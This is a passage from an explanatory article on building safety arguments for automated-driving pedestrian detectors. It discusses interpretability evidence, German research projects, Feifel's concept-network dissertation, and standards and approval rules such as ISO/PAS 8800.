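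The smaller goals also have to imply the larger one, and a gap between them can be hard to see in a drawing. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) identifies such a gap in a very short argument. A detector sometimes draws boxes that are too small, so a second program makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. The argument for this measure is that the enlarged boxes cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data, and that the training data faithfully represent the road. These two statements do not imply that the enlarged boxes also cover pedestrians on the road, although they seem to.

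A theorem prover could not derive that goal. The first statement is about the label $L$ that an annotator drew, whereas the goal is about the pedestrian $P$. For an enlarged box $E$, the argument needs the step

$$(E\supseteq L)\wedge(L\supseteq P)\rightarrow(E\supseteq P),$$

and also the claim $L\supseteq P$, meaning that every label surrounds the whole pedestrian. An engineer could be certain of both original statements and still be wrong about the goal. Some methods combine the confidence in each piece of evidence into a single figure for the goal, and Cheng, Schuster and Burton conclude that such a figure is only an upper limit.

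### A template with a place for each method

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) gives a template for the part of the argument tree that concerns the network. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch covers the development process. The other covers each network fault that could lead to a hazard, with arguments that such faults are improbable and that safety mechanisms deal with those that remain.

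To show that faults are improbable, the template sets three goals. The network performs safely on a representative test set, it withstands relevant disturbances of its input, and it uses correct concepts and relations. Interpretability methods support the third goal, which the template divides further:

| Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network uses the essential concepts | Feature visualisation, attribution, concept analysis |
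| The rules extracted from it are sensible | Local rule extraction (for single outputs) and global rule extraction (for the whole network) |
| It includes known facts about the domain | Formal verification of given rules, or training that enforces them |

The last two goals are alternative ways to show that the network reasons sensibly. Schwalbe and Schels give examples of given rules, such as that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian and that detection should not depend on the colour of clothing.

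The template shows where each result belongs, but not how good it has to be. In the same paper, Schwalbe and Schels looked for a representation of the digit 3 inside a network that recognises traffic signs with 98.2% accuracy. A network that tells speed limits apart must distinguish digits, so a clear representation of "3" would support the first goal in the table. The best concept model reached an average overlap score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect, but the same method scored only 0.09 without a preliminary training step for the concept model. The sign network was the same both times, so a low score may only mean that the engineer trained the concept model badly.

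*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a later overview, sets conditions for accepting a method's results as evidence. The method must measure what the claim requires, people must know that it works, and the engineer must have applied it correctly. For heatmaps and concept models, the first two conditions are usually the difficult ones to meet.

### One claim and three kinds of evidence

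The claim "the pedestrian detector does not depend on the background" is probably false for every detector if taken literally, because surroundings help to identify a small or blurred figure. A safety case needs a version that a test can refute, such as "if only the background changes, the detector loses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians within braking distance" (all numbers in this example are invented).

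For a heatmap study, the engineer takes 3,000 detected pedestrians and computes how much of the attribution falls inside each person's outline. In 60 images most of it falls outside, and nearly all of those images show a zebra crossing. The engineer can now suspect that the detector relies on zebra crossings, without having had to propose this beforehand. The study assumes that the highlighted pixels influenced the output, which the engineer has to test with the randomisation and covering checks described earlier. It also leaves out every pedestrian the detector missed, some perhaps because they stood in an unusual place. The engineer can partly make up for this by computing heatmaps for the low "person" scores where the missed pedestrians stood.

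A concept check could then test the suspected feature across the whole data set. If moving the activations along a direction for "zebra crossing" usually raises the person score, the detector's sensitivity to crossings extends beyond those 60 images. This assumes that the direction represents crossings rather than something that often appears with them, such as groups of people. A good result for crossings also doesn't rule out a similar problem with bus stops or shop fronts, which can be checked only if they have been labelled too.

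An extracted rule can show how the concepts combine. Suppose the engineer trains a decision tree on scores for body parts and surroundings, and the tree predicts a person if there is a head and a torso, or if there are legs and a crossing. The crossing would then matter only when something hides the upper body. Neither of the other methods would easily reveal this. But if the tree agrees with the detector on 98% of images, all the cases in which the background matters could be among the other 2%. Even a tree that doesn't use crossings would not show that the detector ignores them, because the tree may use another input that usually occurs with them.

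None of the three results tests the claim directly, so the engineer has to place the same pedestrians in front of different backgrounds and count how many the detector loses. By the formula for zero observed disagreements, 3,000 independent trials without a loss would support the limit of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, for the kinds of background in the sample. The interpretability results help here mainly by indicating which backgrounds and poses to include.

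In practice, the three methods share the same images and often the same labels, so it would also be a mistake to treat their results as independent evidence. If each method had a 10% chance of overlooking a dangerous dependence and these chances were independent, the chance that all three overlook it would be one in 1,000. But if no image shows snow, all three will miss whatever the detector does in snow.

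### The German projects

The project KI Absicherung (roughly "AI safeguarding") tried to build such an argument on an industrial scale. According to the German science news service idw, it began in 2019 as the first of four related projects and brought together car manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes. The partners developed an example argument and process for pedestrian detection, as the research institute fortiss describes in *KI Absicherung*. They presented their results in Berlin in June 2022.

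Schwalbe describes the project's vision as making the safety of such functions "provable". The argument connects requirements, training, tests and metrics for a detector that works on single frames from a camera or laser scanner. In her overview, incomprehensible behaviour is one of many safety concerns, along with poor labels, unreliable confidence scores and sensitivity to small disturbances. She lists heatmaps as plausibility checks and uses concept analysis to check the rule that a head implies a person. This rule check uses the method from the fuzzy logic experiments, so an assessor would need the monitor's error rates as well as the rule.

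A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes three pedestrian detection use cases of increasing complexity and a safety argument that covers the function's whole life, including monitoring after release. The institute is developing a formal way to measure how fully a component meets its safety requirements and how much confidence the argument deserves. The partners also want to standardise training and validation data so that others can reuse them, according to *Safe AI Engineering* from the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

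The project scheduled a public midterm event in Hanover for September 2026 on whether industry is ready for safe AI in real use (IAA TRANSPORTATION, *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event*). Fraunhofer IKS lists explainability among the partners' methods but reports no results on how much it adds to the safety argument.

### Building the evidence into the network

In his University of Oldenburg dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Patrick Feifel (2025) excludes post-hoc methods and instead designs the network so that its activations have a structure an engineer can test. The network learns one vector each for head, torso, arm and leg. It labels a small region of the image by measuring how close the region's activations are to these vectors. Training pulls the activations of each body part towards its vector and pushes those of the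 background away.

Feifel argues that training a network to have a specified structure provides better evidence than finding clusters in an ordinary network afterwards. The designer states in advance which structure should exist and which part of the training produces it, then checks whether the structure exists.

His safety argument has two main branches. The first concerns the pedestrians who matter most, which he defines by braking distance. For a speed $v$ in metres per second, the distance in metres is

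$$d=2+4+\left\lceil\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}\right\rceil+\lceil 0.4\,v\rceil,$$

with friction $\mu=0.3$ and $g=9.81$ m/s². The first two terms are a margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, and the last covers 0.4 seconds of processing. Feifel gives 24 m for 30 km/h and 48 m for 50 km/h. His formula actually yields 22 m and 45 m, but the error is harmless because it only moves a few more pedestrians into the nearer groups.

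He then computes how many clearly visible pedestrians the network misses, averaged over several permitted rates of "ghost" detections, which are false detections with no pedestrian nearby. The second branch concerns interpretability and uses a measure of cluster quality,

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the distance from a body part's activations to its vector and $b$ is the distance from background activations to the same vector. A value near 1 means that the two are well separated. The table compares the concept network with an ordinary one that also labels body parts, on synthetic images.

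| Measure | Ordinary network | Concept network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed within 24 m, first feature extractor | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Missed at 24 to 48 m, first feature extractor | 1.95% | 1.69% |
| Missed within 24 m, second feature extractor | 3.24% | 3.38% |
| Missed at 24 to 48 m, second feature extractor | 1.79% | 1.92% |
| Cluster quality, median distances | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Cluster quality, near-worst distances | −0.19 | 0.91 |

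The interpretable structure reduced detection performance only slightly or not at all. It didn't reliably improve performance either, since whether performance rises or falls depends on the feature extractor (the part of the network that computes the activations).

The last row is a problem. The near-worst version uses almost the largest $a$ and almost the smallest $b$, so it can never exceed the median version. The ordinary network's scores follow this pattern, but the concept network has a near-worst score of 0.91 and a median score of 0.85. At least one of these values must have been calculated differently from how Feifel describes. An assessor would have to resolve this discrepancy before accepting the measure as evidence.

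Feifel also reports a statistical test in which correctly labelled body parts lie significantly closer to their vectors than background does. That result was almost guaranteed, because the network labels a region as an arm only if its activations lie close to the "arm" vector.

A test on real photographs gives more convincing support. After training only on synthetic images, the concept network missed 9.98% of the nearby pedestrians and the ordinary network missed 11.74%. The overlap between predicted and true body parts was 60% for the concept network and 48% for the ordinary one. After further training on unlabelled photographs, the concept network's miss rate fell to 3.09%. An ordinary network trained on labelled photographs missed 0.24%, so real labels helped far more than interpretable structure.

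The dissertation's argument for the claim about the background is missing an important step. The distances explain the body part labels, but separate outputs predict each pedestrian's box, and simple rules then combine the labels and boxes. Good clusters therefore don't show that the boxes are independent of the background. Feifel also marks the robustness and uncertainty branches of his argument as incomplete.

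### From a good score to a safe function

What would a cluster quality of 0.85 have to do with the number of pedestrians a car misses? Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions* (2019), write the general form of the question as an implication:

$$E(s)>T\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr(\text{the function meets its guarantee})>C.$$

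$E(s)$ is a method's score on a sample $s$, $T$ is the pass mark, and $C$ is the performance that the safety case needs. A separate confidence argument has to justify inferring $C$ from a score that meets $T$. It must show that the sample can expose the relevant faults and represents real driving conditions, that the score is related to real performance, and that the result extends to situations outside the sample.

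Ordinary test data do reasonably well on the second of these points, because a missed pedestrian in a realistic image is directly relevant. They do worse on the others. A test set can share the biases of the training set, and it may not reveal a systematic fault such as relying too much on legs.

Burton and colleagues searched a pedestrian detector for feature maps that respond to the lower body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 street images from Munich. Ten selected maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases before the covering and in only 5% to 25% afterward. They conclude that the network has learned features for particular body parts. Because counting missed and false detections of partly hidden pedestrians would not have revealed this, they question how well test sets can expose faults related to hidden body parts.

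The doubt about test sets is reasonable, but the experiment is only weak evidence that these maps represent legs. A map that responds to any textured object in that position would also stop responding when something covers the object. Replacing the legs with a suitcase would have been a useful control. The experiment measured only activations, so it also doesn't show how much the detections depended on these maps.

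Burton and colleagues judge that existing methods, including conventional testing, provide "evidence of only limited value" for a safety case, but they hope that a combination of methods will be convincing. The most obvious gap for interpretability scores is that they have not been linked to performance. One could train 20 detectors, measure their cluster quality or their reliance on the background, and check whether better scores predict fewer missed pedestrians in a new city. If they didn't, the score should not be used as evidence in the safety case.

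### Starting from the vehicle's behaviour

In *What's Really Different with AI*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that research separates AI problems too strictly from the general problem of driving in an open world. They want engineers to first define safe behaviour for the vehicle, independently of its implementation, and then derive requirements for the network from that definition.

Their example is a car passing a row of parked vehicles, where a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car drives too fast to stop in time because its specification left out hidden areas. A car with hand-written software could have the same fault. Once engineers recognise the fault, they can require the car to respond to hidden road users and the training data to include labelled hidden areas. A heatmap of the pedestrian detector wouldn't have helped, because the detector has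 nothing to detect until the pedestrian appears.

This is a strong argument about where to begin, but a safety case still needs evidence about the network. Schwalbe and Schels argue for looking inside the network on the usual grounds that the range of possible inputs is too complex for tests alone. Vehicle tests alone are not enough either, because to show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one serious collision in 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without one. If the network is then retrained, it may no longer behave like the one that was tested.

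The cyclist test by Kenny and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. The planner ignored the cyclist, so a separate safety system stopped the car. The behavioural evidence may be enough for a safety case that relies on that separate system. But a safety case that counts the planner and the safety system as two layers of protection is wrong, and the car's behaviour alone would not have shown this.

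Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two levels is unfinished. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the safety of a whole vehicle and how to turn such a measure into a pass mark for a perception network. Until they have a method for this, an engineer cannot work out from "at most one collision per 100 million kilometres" how much reliance on zebra crossings is acceptable.

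### ISO/PAS 8800 and the approval rules

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, leaves the same gap. According to Nolte and colleagues, it assumes that engineers have already analysed the vehicle's safety and written safety requirements. It gives guidance on processes, including monitoring the AI throughout its life, and calls for traceability from vehicle-level safety to AI-specific safety, but provides no specific method for establishing it. A manufacturer could use a concept check or an extracted rule to establish part of that traceability, but would have to justify the choice.

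Approval rules concentrate on the vehicle and its manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the approval authority to examine the manufacturer's safety concept and test the vehicle. The EU's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles adds an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. This requirement doesn't apply directly to vehicles under type approval, but lawmakers have to take it into account when they write future vehicle rules.

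The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal authority approves an automated driving system before sale. China's 2023 pilot scheme allows selected vehicles on public roads after product tests and a safety assessment.

None of these texts requires heatmaps, concept analysis or rule extraction. A manufacturer that has to submit a safety concept can include such results, and the assessor decides how strong they are as evidence. All five jurisdictions were working on new rules in 2026, so the details may change.

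There is a case for letting manufacturers choose their own methods. Adler (2022), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, argues that regulation should address the claims at the top of a safety case, because requirements further down may not belong to a valid argument for a particular system and can restrict designs or add cost for no benefit. A rule requiring heatmaps would be an example, since a manufacturer could satisfy it with a method whose maps barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random values.
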